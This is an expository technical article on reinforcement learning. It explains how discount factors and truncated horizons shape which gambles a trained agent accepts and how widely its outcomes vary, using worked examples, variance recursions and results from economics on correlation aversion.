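# How discount rates and planning horizons act as risk attitudes in trained agents

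## Discount factors, horizons and the spread of outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act and giving it numerical rewards for what follows. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that earns the largest total reward on average. To calculate that total, designers use either a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, or a horizon, which ends the count after a set number of steps. Neither is defined in terms of risk, and designers usually choose them to make training work. The choice can still change which gambles the agent accepts, and so the chance that a run ends very well or very badly. This change is called an implicit risk attitude because nobody gave the agent an objective about risk.

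### The return and its cut-offs

At every step the agent finds itself in a state (a description of its situation) and takes an action. The environment answers with a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, weighted as the training objective prescribes. In the standard form each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

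G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which practitioners call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. This is only a rule of thumb, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small share of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, covering 95% of the weight takes 299 steps, and covering 99% takes 459.

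A truncated horizon T, by contrast, counts rewards in full up to step T and not at all afterwards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares how far ahead an agent looks under each rule as time passes. With a constant γ the distance stays the same, while with a fixed end date it shrinks. Ten steps before the end of a 100-step task, an agent with T = 100 considers only the ten remaining steps, but an agent with γ = 0.99 and no end date looks as far ahead as it did at the start.

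### Why designers discount

Discounting is used partly for mathematical reasons. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the discounted sum of an endless series of rewards is finite. Discounting also makes the Bellman operator, which recomputes each state's value from the next reward and the value of the next state, a contraction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that each update therefore shrinks the differences between rival estimates until they converge on one answer. Tasks with a known end don't need discounting for these purposes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the finite-horizon version omits γ and so avoids a systematic bias towards early rewards.

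Estimates that include distant rewards are also noisier and harder to learn, because those rewards depend on many chance events along the way. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm stopped working once γ rose above 0.99, even though the task had a finite length. Language models can show a similar problem. *GR-OPD* (2026) trained small "student" models on a teacher model's feedback about the students' own text. In two of the student-teacher pairings, the reward with γ = 1 rose at first and then fell as the responses kept getting longer, whereas with γ = 0.99 it continued to improve.

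The discount factor can also describe a real property of a person or a task. Economists treat it as a person's willingness to trade present for future consumption. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) explains that a constant discount factor γ is equivalent to a known, constant chance that the task ends at each step.

In practice, developers mostly treat γ as a setting to tune. *XQCfD* (2026), a method for training agents from earlier data, sets γ so that the effective horizon is one fifth of the episode length, but keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 steps gets γ = 0.99. The one-fifth ratio was not derived from what the agent's owner wants. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues more generally that researchers have historically used a fixed discount factor for practical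 reasons, and that nobody has established that it suits preferences in general. This matters for risk because a discount factor chosen to stabilize learning also determines how much weight the agent gives to a late disaster.

### Whose horizon?

The word "horizon" covers at least three things that can differ within a single system.

γ or T sets the horizon in the training objective. A planner's look-ahead, the number of steps it simulates before acting, can be very short without making the agent short-sighted. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the rewards of the next few steps to a learned estimate of all later rewards. Versions that looked five and nine steps ahead eventually performed equally well, although the nine-step version reached that performance faster. Shortening the look-ahead reduces accuracy and saves computing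 time, but it doesn't change the objective as long as the estimate of later rewards is good.

The judging horizon is the period over which the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, counts the results. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that researchers train agents on Atari games with a discount factor but report undiscounted scores per episode, which most of the agents do not optimise.

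Raising γ does not always close the gap between the training and judging horizons. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) built small tasks judged on the undiscounted reward of the first 12 steps. In one task, a large prize lay far off and a small one lay closer. The optimal policy for a high γ went for the large prize first and ran out of time to reach the small one. The optimal policy for a low γ went for the small prize first and collected both within the 12 steps. High values of γ did better in a different task, where the agent had to take a small loss to reach a large later gain.

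When people say that AI systems have ever longer "time horizons", they mean something different from the horizons discussed above. They are referring to a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is likely to succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard a task the system can manage. It doesn't measure how long the system runs, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Two systems with the same score could also have been trained with quite different values of γ.

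### Describing the spread

The achieved outcome is what the principal ends up with, counted over the judging horizon and without the training discount. Run the same policy many times and the outcomes vary. The outcome distribution lists the probabilities of all of them. Four invented policies, each with a mean outcome of 50, show what there is to measure:

| Policy | Outcomes | Variance | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% | Certainty equivalent, β = 0.1 |
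|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Narrow | 40 or 60, even odds | 100 | 40 | 40 | 45.7 |
| Split | 0 or 100, even odds | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Rare loss | 51 with probability 99%, −49 with probability 1% | 99 | 41 | −49 | −3.0 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Both of Narrow's outcomes lie 10 away from its mean of 50, so its variance is 100. Rare loss has almost the same variance, but its worst outcome is much lower. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst given share of outcomes. Over the worst 1%, it is 40 for Narrow and −49 for Rare loss. The comparison depends heavily on the share chosen, and over the worst 10% Rare loss looks slightly better than Narrow. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) distinguishes CVaR, which concerns the tail, from variance control, which suppresses overall spread.

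Neither number shows the shape of the distribution. Suppose each result includes random noise with a standard deviation of 15. Narrow's two values then merge into a single peak, or mode, around 50. Split keeps two peaks, one near 0 and one near 100, so results close to its mean of 50 are rare.

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an agent values as much as a gamble. The certainty equivalents in the table come from the entropic risk measure, −(1/β) · ln E[e^(−βX)], where X is the outcome and E is the probability-weighted average. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) derives this measure from exponential utility. A positive β means risk aversion, a negative β means risk-seeking, and as β approaches 0 the measure approaches the plain mean. Narrow's certainty equivalent is 45.7 when β = 0.1 and 54.3 when β = −0.1.

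An agent's risk attitude is how it ranks gambles with equal means. A risk-averse agent ranks Steady above Narrow and Narrow above Split, because each step down that list only spreads the outcomes further apart. A risk-seeking agent reverses the order, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Agents that can reasonably be called cautious may still disagree about Narrow and Rare loss. The agent with β = 0.1 much prefers Narrow, while one that evaluates only the worst 10% of outcomes prefers Rare loss.

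### A test for an implicit risk attitude

The test for whether γ or T acts as a risk attitude is to hold the environment and rewards fixed, change only that parameter, and check whether the outcome distribution changes as it would under a change in risk aversion. If a designer lowers γ and the outcomes become more spread out, the spread alone does not show that the agent has become bolder.

A grid example in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) shows why the last part is needed. The agent picks one of six targets, which give rewards after different delays. Among them are an even-odds gamble on 40 or 0 at step 1, one on 70 or 0 at step 3, one on 40 or 10 at step 5, a sure 20 at step 7, and a gamble on 70 or 20 at step 9. At γ = 0.8, an agent that maximises expected return chooses the gamble on 70 or 0, a risk-averse agent with β = 0.5 chooses 40 or 10, and one with β =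 1.5 chooses the sure 20. As expected, the gap between the good and bad outcomes falls from 70 to 30 to 0.

If the agent stays risk-neutral and only γ varies, then with the same payoffs it chooses a gamble on 70 or 20 at γ = 0.99, 70 or 0 at γ = 0.8, and 40 or 0 at γ = 0.7. Its attitude to risk never changes. But the gap between outcomes grows from 50 to 70, then shrinks to 40, so judging by variance would wrongly suggest that the agent became more risk-seeking and then more risk-averse. The first gamble is at least as good as the second whether the agent is lucky or not, so no attitude to risk could explain giving it up. The agent accepts the worse gamble to receive its payoff six steps sooner, and the test should count that only as impatience.

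Other cases do pass. There are three routes by which γ or T can reach the outcome distribution, and they call for different remedies.

Discounting can change which gambles an agent accepts, because it changes the relative weight of payoffs that arrive at different times. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure 50 now and a venture that costs 40 now and, 100 steps later, pays 200 or nothing at even odds. The venture has a mean of 60, so an agent with γ = 1 takes it. At γ = 0.99 the prize keeps only 37% of its weight, the venture's expected return drops to about −3, and the agent takes the 50. The agent's principal then gets a certain 50 instead of an even chance of 160 or −40, which has a higher mean, just as if the agent had become risk-averse.

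The horizon T can also exclude some consequences from the objective. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 51 and an immediate 60 that carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 later. The gamble's true mean is 50. If T falls before the loss, the objective includes only the 60, so the agent takes the gamble. To the principal this looks like a taste for risk, but the agent's objective contained no risk. Such cut-offs can be unintentional. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes environments that end only because of an artificial step limit, so value estimates omit anything after it. It proposes running episodes past the limit until the omitted remainder is small. At γ = 0.99, with rewards of at most 1 per step, getting that remainder below 1 takes 459 extra steps.

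Finally, changing the discount factor γ may make learning noisier or steadier, so that training finds a different policy from the one the objective favours. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that, for a basic method of learning values from samples, lowering γ has the same effect as keeping it and adding a penalty on large value estimates, once the rewards and the learning rate are rescaled. The penalty's weight is (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), where γₑ is the factor that the task calls for, so going from 0.99 to 0.9 gives a weight of 0.05. When data were scarce, a lower γ gave markedly better value estimates on average across 1,000 random grid worlds. Lowering γ also helps when planning with a learned model of the environment. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports earlier work in which intermediate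 discount factors did best, and the best discount factor rose as the model became more accurate.

Random differences between training runs can widen the outcome distribution even if no agent chose a wider gamble. If the environment is small enough, experimenters can remove this noise by computing the exact optimal policy for each γ. Otherwise, they have to train many copies of the agent at each setting and separate the variation between copies from the variation between episodes of a single copy.

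## How discounting and cut-offs change the spread of a fixed policy's returns

Changing γ or T does not change how an agent with a fixed policy acts. Unless the cut-off actually stops the run, the principal gets the same outcomes. Only the return changes, because the training objective weights the same events differently. The return can therefore become much less variable while the outcomes remain just as variable.

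### Independent rewards

Suppose that the rewards at different steps are independent, each with mean μ and variance σ². Means add up, so the expected return is μ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = μ/(1−γ). Variances of independent quantities add up too, but multiplying a reward by γᵗ multiplies its variance by γ²ᵗ. The variance of the return is therefore σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²). Dividing its square root, the standard deviation, by the mean gives the relative spread:

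(σ/μ) · √((1−γ)/(1+γ))

| γ | Mean, in units of μ | Standard deviation, in units of σ | Relative spread, in units of σ/μ | Cut-off T with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.29 | 0.229 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.09 | 0.071 | 199 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 0.022 | 1,999 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 makes the mean return a hundred times larger but the standard deviation only about ten times larger. The spread relative to the mean falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, because more steps count and good and bad ones cancel out. This applies to rewards that add up, but not to wealth that compounds.

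A return cut off after T steps has mean Tμ, variance Tσ² and relative spread (σ/μ)/√T. A cut-off at 100 steps gives the same mean as γ = 0.99, but a standard deviation of 10σ instead of 7.1σ. The discounted sum varies less because it spreads the same total weight over several hundred steps, and so averages over more rewards. A cut-off return needs (1+γ)/(1−γ) = 199 steps, nearly twice the effective horizon, to have the same relative spread as the discounted sum.

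The equivalence between a constant γ and a constant chance of ending holds for the mean return but not for its spread. Feinberg and Fei (2009), in *An Inequality for Variances of the Discounted Rewards*, proved that a random stop never gives a smaller variance than the equivalent discount weights, and usually gives a larger one. In one of their examples, the agent earns 1 per step, starting one step from now. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the return is always 99. With a 1% chance of stopping at each step, the undiscounted total also averages 99, but its standard deviation is 99.5. So if γ represents a real risk that the task will end, the variance of the discounted return leaves out the spread that this risk causes.

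### Sobel's recursion

In most tasks the rewards depend on the state, and the simple formula no longer applies. The operations researcher Matthew Sobel showed in 1982 how to calculate the variance from one state to the next. Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues, in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance*, build on that work and give the recursion in a particularly simple form. Let j(s) be the expected return from state s and v(s) its variance. After one step the agent has received a reward r and reached a new state s′. The surprise in that step is δ = r + γj(s′) − j(s), the amount by which its prospects turned out better or worse than expected. Then

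v(s) = E[δ² + γ²v(s′)]

The factor γ² comes from squaring the difference between the actual return from s and its expected value. This difference is the surprise δ plus γ times the corresponding difference for the return from s′. Its square contains δ², γ² times the square of the later difference, and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the later difference averages to zero whatever δ was. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, derives the same result and points out that the variance is an ordinary discounted value. Its "reward" is the expected squared surprise, and its discount factor is γ². At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps for the mean but about 50 for the variance.

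We can check the recursion using independent rewards. Every state then has the same expected return, so the surprise is r − μ. The recursion becomes v = σ² + γ²v, which again gives v = σ²/(1−γ²).

If the number of states is finite, the recursion is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve without simulating episodes. *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives the solution as ψ = (I − γ²P)⁻¹θ, where ψ lists the variances of all states, P contains the probabilities of moving between them, I is the identity matrix and θ lists the variances that arise in a single step. This formula requires the state to fully determine the reward. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) extends Sobel's equations for the mean and the mean square to undiscounted tasks that end. Because γ = 1 until the end, the variance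 in these tasks is the expected sum of all the squared surprises. With a fixed cut-off, the state must also include the number of steps left.

Variance is harder to work with once the policy can change. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization* (2024) notes that the operator in Sobel's variance equation is not monotone. Making the return from a later state less variable can therefore make the whole return more variable. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a sure 10 or to a choice between a sure 0 and an even gamble on 9 or 11. Choosing the sure 0 removes all variance after the flip but gives an overall variance of 25, while the gamble gives 0.5. Xia avoids this problem by comparing only policies that have the same expected return from every state. Finding the least variable of these policies is an ordinary discounted problem.

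There is also no similar recursion for most other descriptions of a distribution. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that, in effect, the only finite sets of statistics that such step-by-step updates can calculate exactly are moments (the mean, the mean square, the mean cube and so on). An agent can learn to approximate quantiles, which describe the tails, but it can't calculate them exactly this way. Representing the exact shape of a return distribution takes more than a few numbers per state.

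### Steady returns, variable outcomes

The variance of the return is discounted at γ², so it gives late events even less weight than the mean does. Suppose a policy earns 1 at each of 300 steps but has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 after 200 steps. The principal ends up with either 300 or −700, and the standard deviation of this achieved outcome is 99.5. The standard deviation of the return is 13.3 at γ = 0.99 and less than one ten-millionth at γ = 0.9, so a designer who checked only the return at γ = 0.9 would think the policy was riskless.

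Using the right horizon removes that error, but a small variance still doesn't guarantee safety. In *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) consider a gambler who wins or loses a dollar on each fair bet and has to stop at zero. They define risk as the chance of going bankrupt within a set number of bets. Over ten bets, a gambler who starts with $1 goes bankrupt about 75% of the time, while one who starts with $11 cannot. The variance of the final fortune is about 4.2 for the poorer gambler and 10 for the richer one. The poorer gambler's results vary less because most of them are zero, so limiting the variance would favour the more dangerous position.

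### Luck that lasts

The averaging in the table depends on rewards being independent across steps. If the environment instead draws a reward at the start and, at each later step, keeps it with probability ρ or draws a new one with probability 1−ρ, the relative spread for independent rewards is multiplied by √((1+γρ)/(1−γρ)). With ρ = 0.99, a draw lasts 100 steps on average, and the relative spread, in units of σ/μ, is 0.96 at γ = 0.9, 0.71 at γ = 0.99 and 0.30 at γ = 0.999. Raising the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 reduces the relative spread by only about a quarter, because even 100 steps contain only about one new draw.

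If the first draw lasts forever (ρ = 1), the relative spread is σ/μ at every γ and every cut-off. In Sobel's recursion, all the variance comes from the first step, when the agent learns what it will receive from then on. The return differs from its mean by (r−μ)/(1−γ), so its variance is σ²/(1−γ)² and its standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean as γ rises. A robot with a badly calibrated camera is in roughly this position, because it makes the same mistake at every step and running it for longer does not average the mistake away.

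Most tasks lie between these extremes. *On the Total Reward Variance for Continuous-Time Markov Reward Chains* (van Dijk and Sladký, 2006) shows that with finitely many states, the variance of the undiscounted total reward eventually grows in proportion to time, as it does for independent rewards, provided the process keeps moving among its states. If early events can trap the process permanently in a good or a bad region, the variance grows with the square of time. How quickly a longer horizon reduces relative risk, if at all, therefore depends on the environment and cannot be determined from γ alone.

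### Why expected return misses modes

Persistence also changes the shape of the outcome distribution, and here the usual training objective makes no distinction at all. The expected return is

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

The right-hand side contains only the average reward at each step, so it does not depend on how rewards at different steps are related.

Three example environments each last 100 steps, and in each one the reward at any given step is 1 with probability one half and 0 otherwise. The first environment draws a new reward at every step. The second draws one reward and repeats it at every step. The third draws the first reward and then alternates between 0 and 1.

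| Reward | Total over 100 steps | Standard deviation of the total | Expected return, γ = 0.9 | Expected return, γ = 0.99 | Certainty equivalent of the total, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | always 50 | 0 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 50 |
| Redrawn every step | 40 to 60 in 96% of runs | 5 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Drawn once and kept | 0 or 100 | 50 | 5.0 | 31.7 | 6.9 |

All three totals average 50, and the expected returns are equal at every γ and every cut-off. But redrawing gives a single peak around 50, while keeping the first draw gives the same two peaks as the Split policy, at 0 and 100. An agent choosing among the three on expected return would be indifferent, but the entropic risk measure, applied to the total, separates them sharply.

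The modes appear even when the reward does not persist perfectly. If the environment keeps the reward with probability 0.99 at each step, about 30% of runs end with exactly 0 and another 30% with exactly 100, and the standard deviation is 43.

Modes in the discounted return can also be misleading. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Munos, Bellemare and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the redrawn reward with γ = ½ and no final step. The rewards are then the binary digits of the return, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. At γ = ¼ the first reward outweighs all the later ones together, and the return lies either between 0 and ⅓ or between 1 and 1⅓. These two clusters come entirely from the discounting. The undiscounted total over 100 steps still has a single peak at 50. A designer therefore has to judge modes from achieved outcomes.

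The environments have the same mean return only because the policy is fixed. If the agent could give up some reward to replace a bad draw, it would earn a higher mean return when rewards persist, because it could keep the good draws. A risk-neutral agent would then prefer persistent rewards.

Relying on an average was deliberate from early on. In the lecture *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare (2023) quotes Richard Bellman, who in 1957 described the use of some average of the possible outcomes as "fairly unanimously accepted". Munos and colleagues argue that agents should model the whole distribution of returns, because real returns often have several modes, which the mean hides. They also observe that agents built this way mostly used only the mean of the distribution they had learned, so their choices still ignored the separate modes.

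### Does discounting force risk neutrality?

An agent trained to maximize expected return is risk-neutral about its return by construction. It is less obvious whether anyone who discounts must be risk-neutral. Pitis notes that most attempts to justify discounting from axioms have assumed that outcomes are known with certainty, which leaves attitudes to risk open. Sobel is one of the few who started from random streams of rewards.

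Sobel's argument uses four axioms. The first three are that the agent can rank any two streams consistently, that its ranking has no sudden jumps, and that it isn't indifferent between everything. The result depends most on the fourth, called decomposition. Together, the axioms imply that the agent compares streams by their discounted values. Sobel further concluded that if such an agent ranks gambles by expected utility, its utility function must be a straight line, so it is risk-neutral.

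Additivity links the two. If utility is linear, the value of two streams together is the sum of their separate values. If one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails of the same fair coin, holding both guarantees 100. If the agent likes the bets equally and their values add up, it must value each at 50, the bet's mean payoff. A risk-averse agent would value each bet at less than 50 and gain extra value from holding both, because each insures the other, but additivity rules out that extra value.

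Sobel (2024) narrows the claim by showing that the four axioms alone yield a utility function that combines a linear function with a weakly monotonic one. This utility function can be taken as linear only if the converse of the decomposition axiom also holds. Without the converse, preferences can be consistent with discounting and still not be risk-neutral. The size of γ does not affect this, so an agent with additive values is as risk-neutral at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 0.999.

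### Correlation aversion

The additive model leaves out what economists call correlation aversion. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, compare three versions of a gamble that pays either €10 or €5 on each of two dates, with even odds each time. With positive correlation, the person gets the same amount twice, for a total of €20 or €10. With negative correlation, the person gets one of each, which always totals €15. In the third version, the two draws are independent. These versions correspond to the earlier kept, alternating and redrawn rewards, over two steps. A correlation-averse person prefers negative correlation to positive. Discounted expected utility, the standard model in economics, implies indifference among all three.

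The idea goes back to Scott Richard, who in 1975 described it as risk aversion over several goods at once. Money at different dates can play the part of the different goods. Antoine Bommier connected it with saving and risk-taking over time in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, follow Bommier's exposition and measure correlation aversion as

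−2U₁₂/(U₁ + U₂)

U₁ and U₂ are the gains in utility from a little more money at each date. U₁₂ is how much one of those gains changes when the person receives more at the other date. If money matters less to someone who has already been lucky, U₁₂ is negative and the coefficient is positive.

In any discounted sum, U₁₂ is zero, even if the designer first applies a concave function to each reward so that every extra unit within a step counts for less. This makes the agent averse to spread at each step, but it does not separate the three environments above, because their rewards are only 0 and 1 and the function just changes those two numbers. Penalising the variance of each step's reward also fails, because that variance is 0.25 in all three. To separate them, the concave function has to apply to the sum. Andersen and colleagues use such a model, E[φ(D₁u(x₁) + D₂u(x₂))], in which the D terms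 are discount weights, u is the utility of money at one date and φ is a function of the total. A concave φ makes the person averse to correlation, and a linear φ makes them indifferent to it.

The test of the model used a representative sample of Danish adults, who made 40 choices between risky pairs of payments. One option always paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other. The alternative paid either two large amounts or two small ones. The two dates were between two weeks and twelve months apart. On the whole, the participants were correlation-averse, and the additive model did not describe their choices.

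Rohde and Yu found the same average result when they asked participants how much money now would be worth as much as each lottery, but individuals differed widely. Depending on the measure, 29% to 46% were neutral towards correlation, as the additive model predicts, and 21% to 31% preferred more of it. Most participants also reacted differently to positive and negative correlation, which even a curved φ cannot explain if people maximise expected utility. The evidence therefore gives a designer good reason to doubt that additive rewards capture what a principal wants, but it does not support any single replacement.

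Adding a risk attitude may also undermine the reason for discounting. *Once Upon a Time Preference* distinguishes a person's dislike of uneven consumption from an intrinsic dislike of risk, and argues that discounted expected utility neglects intrinsic dislike of risk because it uses one function for both. Once the model allows for a general risk attitude, its rationality constraints eliminate pure time preference, which is valuing something less merely because it comes later. A γ below 1 would then need another justification, such as a real chance that the task will end.

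## Which gambles a discounting agent accepts

When the agent can choose its policy, γ can change the principal's outcomes as well as the return. Two small tasks show that lowering γ can make a risk-neutral agent look reckless in one and timid in the other.

### A late loss

At each step, the agent chooses between a safe option with a reward of 1 and a risky option with a reward of 1.5. Each time it takes the risky option, there is a 1% chance that the run ends right after it receives the reward. Nothing else can end the run.

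With a constant γ and no time limit, the agent faces the same choice at every step, so the best policy is either always to play safe or always to take the risk. Always playing safe has an expected return of 1/(1−γ). An agent that always takes the risk receives each later reward only if the run has lasted until then, so its expected return is 1.5/(1−0.99γ).

| γ | Expected return, safe | Expected return, risky | Choice |
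|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 25.2 | Risky |
| 0.97 | 33.3 | 37.8 | Risky |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50.3 | Risky |
| 0.99 | 100 | 75.4 | Safe |

The two options tie at γ = 50/51, or about 0.980. In a single risky step, the agent gains an extra 0.5 now and accepts a 1% chance of losing all later safe rewards, which are worth γ/(1−γ) today. At γ = 0.99 those rewards are worth 99, so the expected loss is 0.99, more than the 0.5 gained. At γ = 0.97 they are worth 32.3, and the expected loss of 0.32 is smaller than the gain.

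A truncated horizon has a similar effect. If the agent must commit to one option for T steps, the safe one returns T and the risky one averages 150(1−0.99ᵀ). The risky option has the higher average only up to T = 88, where it averages 88.06. An agent that can switch options does better than one committed to either. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the best policy under a fixed end date generally depends on how many steps remain. In basketball, for example, a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. In the late-loss task, the agent should choose the safe option until 41 steps remain and the risky one from then on.

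Suppose the principal counts 200 steps. Playing safe always yields 200. Taking the risk at every step yields about 130 on average, with a standard deviation of 99 and a median of about 104, and 26% of runs beat the safe 200. Totals become gradually less likely as they rise from 1.5, except that 13.5% of runs last to the end and yield exactly 300.

An undiscounted agent that had to commit to one option and judged the 200-step total by the entropic risk measure would take the risky one only if β were below about −0.014. An agent with that β has a strong taste for risk, valuing an even chance of 200 or nothing at about 155. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.97 therefore changes the outcomes as a strong taste for risk would.

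### A late gain

Suppose an agent can choose between 10 now and a gamble that pays 40 or nothing, at even odds, 20 steps later. The gamble's mean payoff is 20, but its expected discounted return is 20γ²⁰, so the agent prefers it only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.966. The agent also refuses the gamble if its planning horizon ends before the payment.

In this task, with a lower γ, the principal gets a sure 10 instead of an even chance of 40 or nothing. An undiscounted agent would turn down the gamble only if it were risk-averse, with β above about 0.061.

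The same agent can face both tasks:

| γ | Late-loss task | Late-gain task |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.966 | Risky, averages 130 over 200 steps | Sure 10 |
| 0.966 to 0.980 | Risky, averages 130 over 200 steps | 40 or nothing |
| Above 0.980 | Safe, always 200 | 40 or nothing |

No single value of β reproduces the first row, because the choice in the late-loss task requires a negative β and the choice in the late-gain task requires a positive one. Impatience alone explains both choices, with no need to assume an attitude to risk.

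### The later tail shrinks

Discounting reduces the weight of whichever tail of a gamble arrives later. In the late-loss task, the extra reward comes at once and the damage comes later, so a low γ makes the gamble look better than it is. The gamble looks worse in the late-gain task because the good tail comes later.

Discounting has no such effect when both tails arrive at the same time. If the sure 10 also arrived after 20 steps, both options would be multiplied by γ²⁰, and the agent would take the gamble at every γ above zero. So to predict the effect of a lower γ, a designer has to know when each option's gains and losses arrive relative to the alternative's, which the variance of the payoffs does not show.

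Tasks with a single reward for success follow the same pattern. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers episodes that pay 1 for success and stop as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. Success at step T is worth γᵀ, so discounting favours the earlier of two equally likely successes and can even favour an earlier success that is less likely. Suppose one plan succeeds 60% of the time after 10 steps and another succeeds 80% of the time after 50 steps. If γ is below about 0.993, as it is at the common setting of 0.99, the agent prefers the quick plan even though it fails twice as often.

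If every episode has the same length and gives its reward at the end, all successes carry the same weight, so any γ above zero leads to the policy most likely to succeed. If episodes can end early, setting γ = 1 has the same effect.

### Jumps and Blackwell optimality

γ does not work like a dial that gradually changes how much risk an agent takes. In the late-loss task, nothing about the outcomes changes as γ rises from 0.1 to 0.98. Between 0.980 and 0.981 the agent switches options, and the principal's average over 200 steps jumps from 130 to a certain 200. The agent's expected return shows no jump, because both options are worth 51 at the threshold. A designer who watched only the return while tuning γ could miss the change completely.

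The agent's choice does eventually settle. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that in any task with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the proof. For a fixed policy, the values of all states solve a set of linear equations, and the solution expresses each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also such a ratio. In the late-loss task, for example, the safe value minus the risky value is

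(0.51γ − 0.5) / ((1−γ)(1−0.99γ))

A ratio of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many points. A finite task has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. So there is a discount factor below 1 beyond which no two of these policies' values cross, and their ranking stays the same.

The argument also implies that the number of jumps is finite. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Richard Smallwood with showing in 1966 that the range of γ can be divided into finitely many intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each one.

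As the discount factor γ rises, an agent can return to a policy that it has abandoned. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 now, or follow a path that gives a reward of 6 after one step and −8 after two. The path is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only for γ between ¼ and ½. At a very low γ the agent gives the 6 little weight, and at a high γ it gives the −8 almost full weight. If a separate coin flip doubles or cancels each of the path's two rewards, the expected returns stay the same but the path becomes a gamble. As γ rises, the agent first refuses the gamble, then accepts it, and then refuses it again. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate any number of times, and that the values of γ where they switch can be chosen in advance. We therefore can't reliably predict what an agent would do at a γ of 0.8 from seeing it become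 bolder when γ fell from 0.99 to 0.9.

It is also hard to know in advance how close to 1 γ must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a general guarantee from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities. For the late-loss task, their formula requires a γ within about 10⁻³⁸ of 1, although the actual threshold is 0.980. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve such guarantees, but some tasks do have extreme thresholds. They cite constructions with n states in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million steps for 60 states. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a computer's limited precision makes values of γ very close to 1 unreliable in practice.

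The wrong γ can cost only so much, at least for a principal who also discounts. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, quote a bound from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. If the principal uses γₑ and the agent optimises a lower γ, and rewards lie between 0 and R, the principal's expected loss is at most

R(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γ)(1−γₑ))

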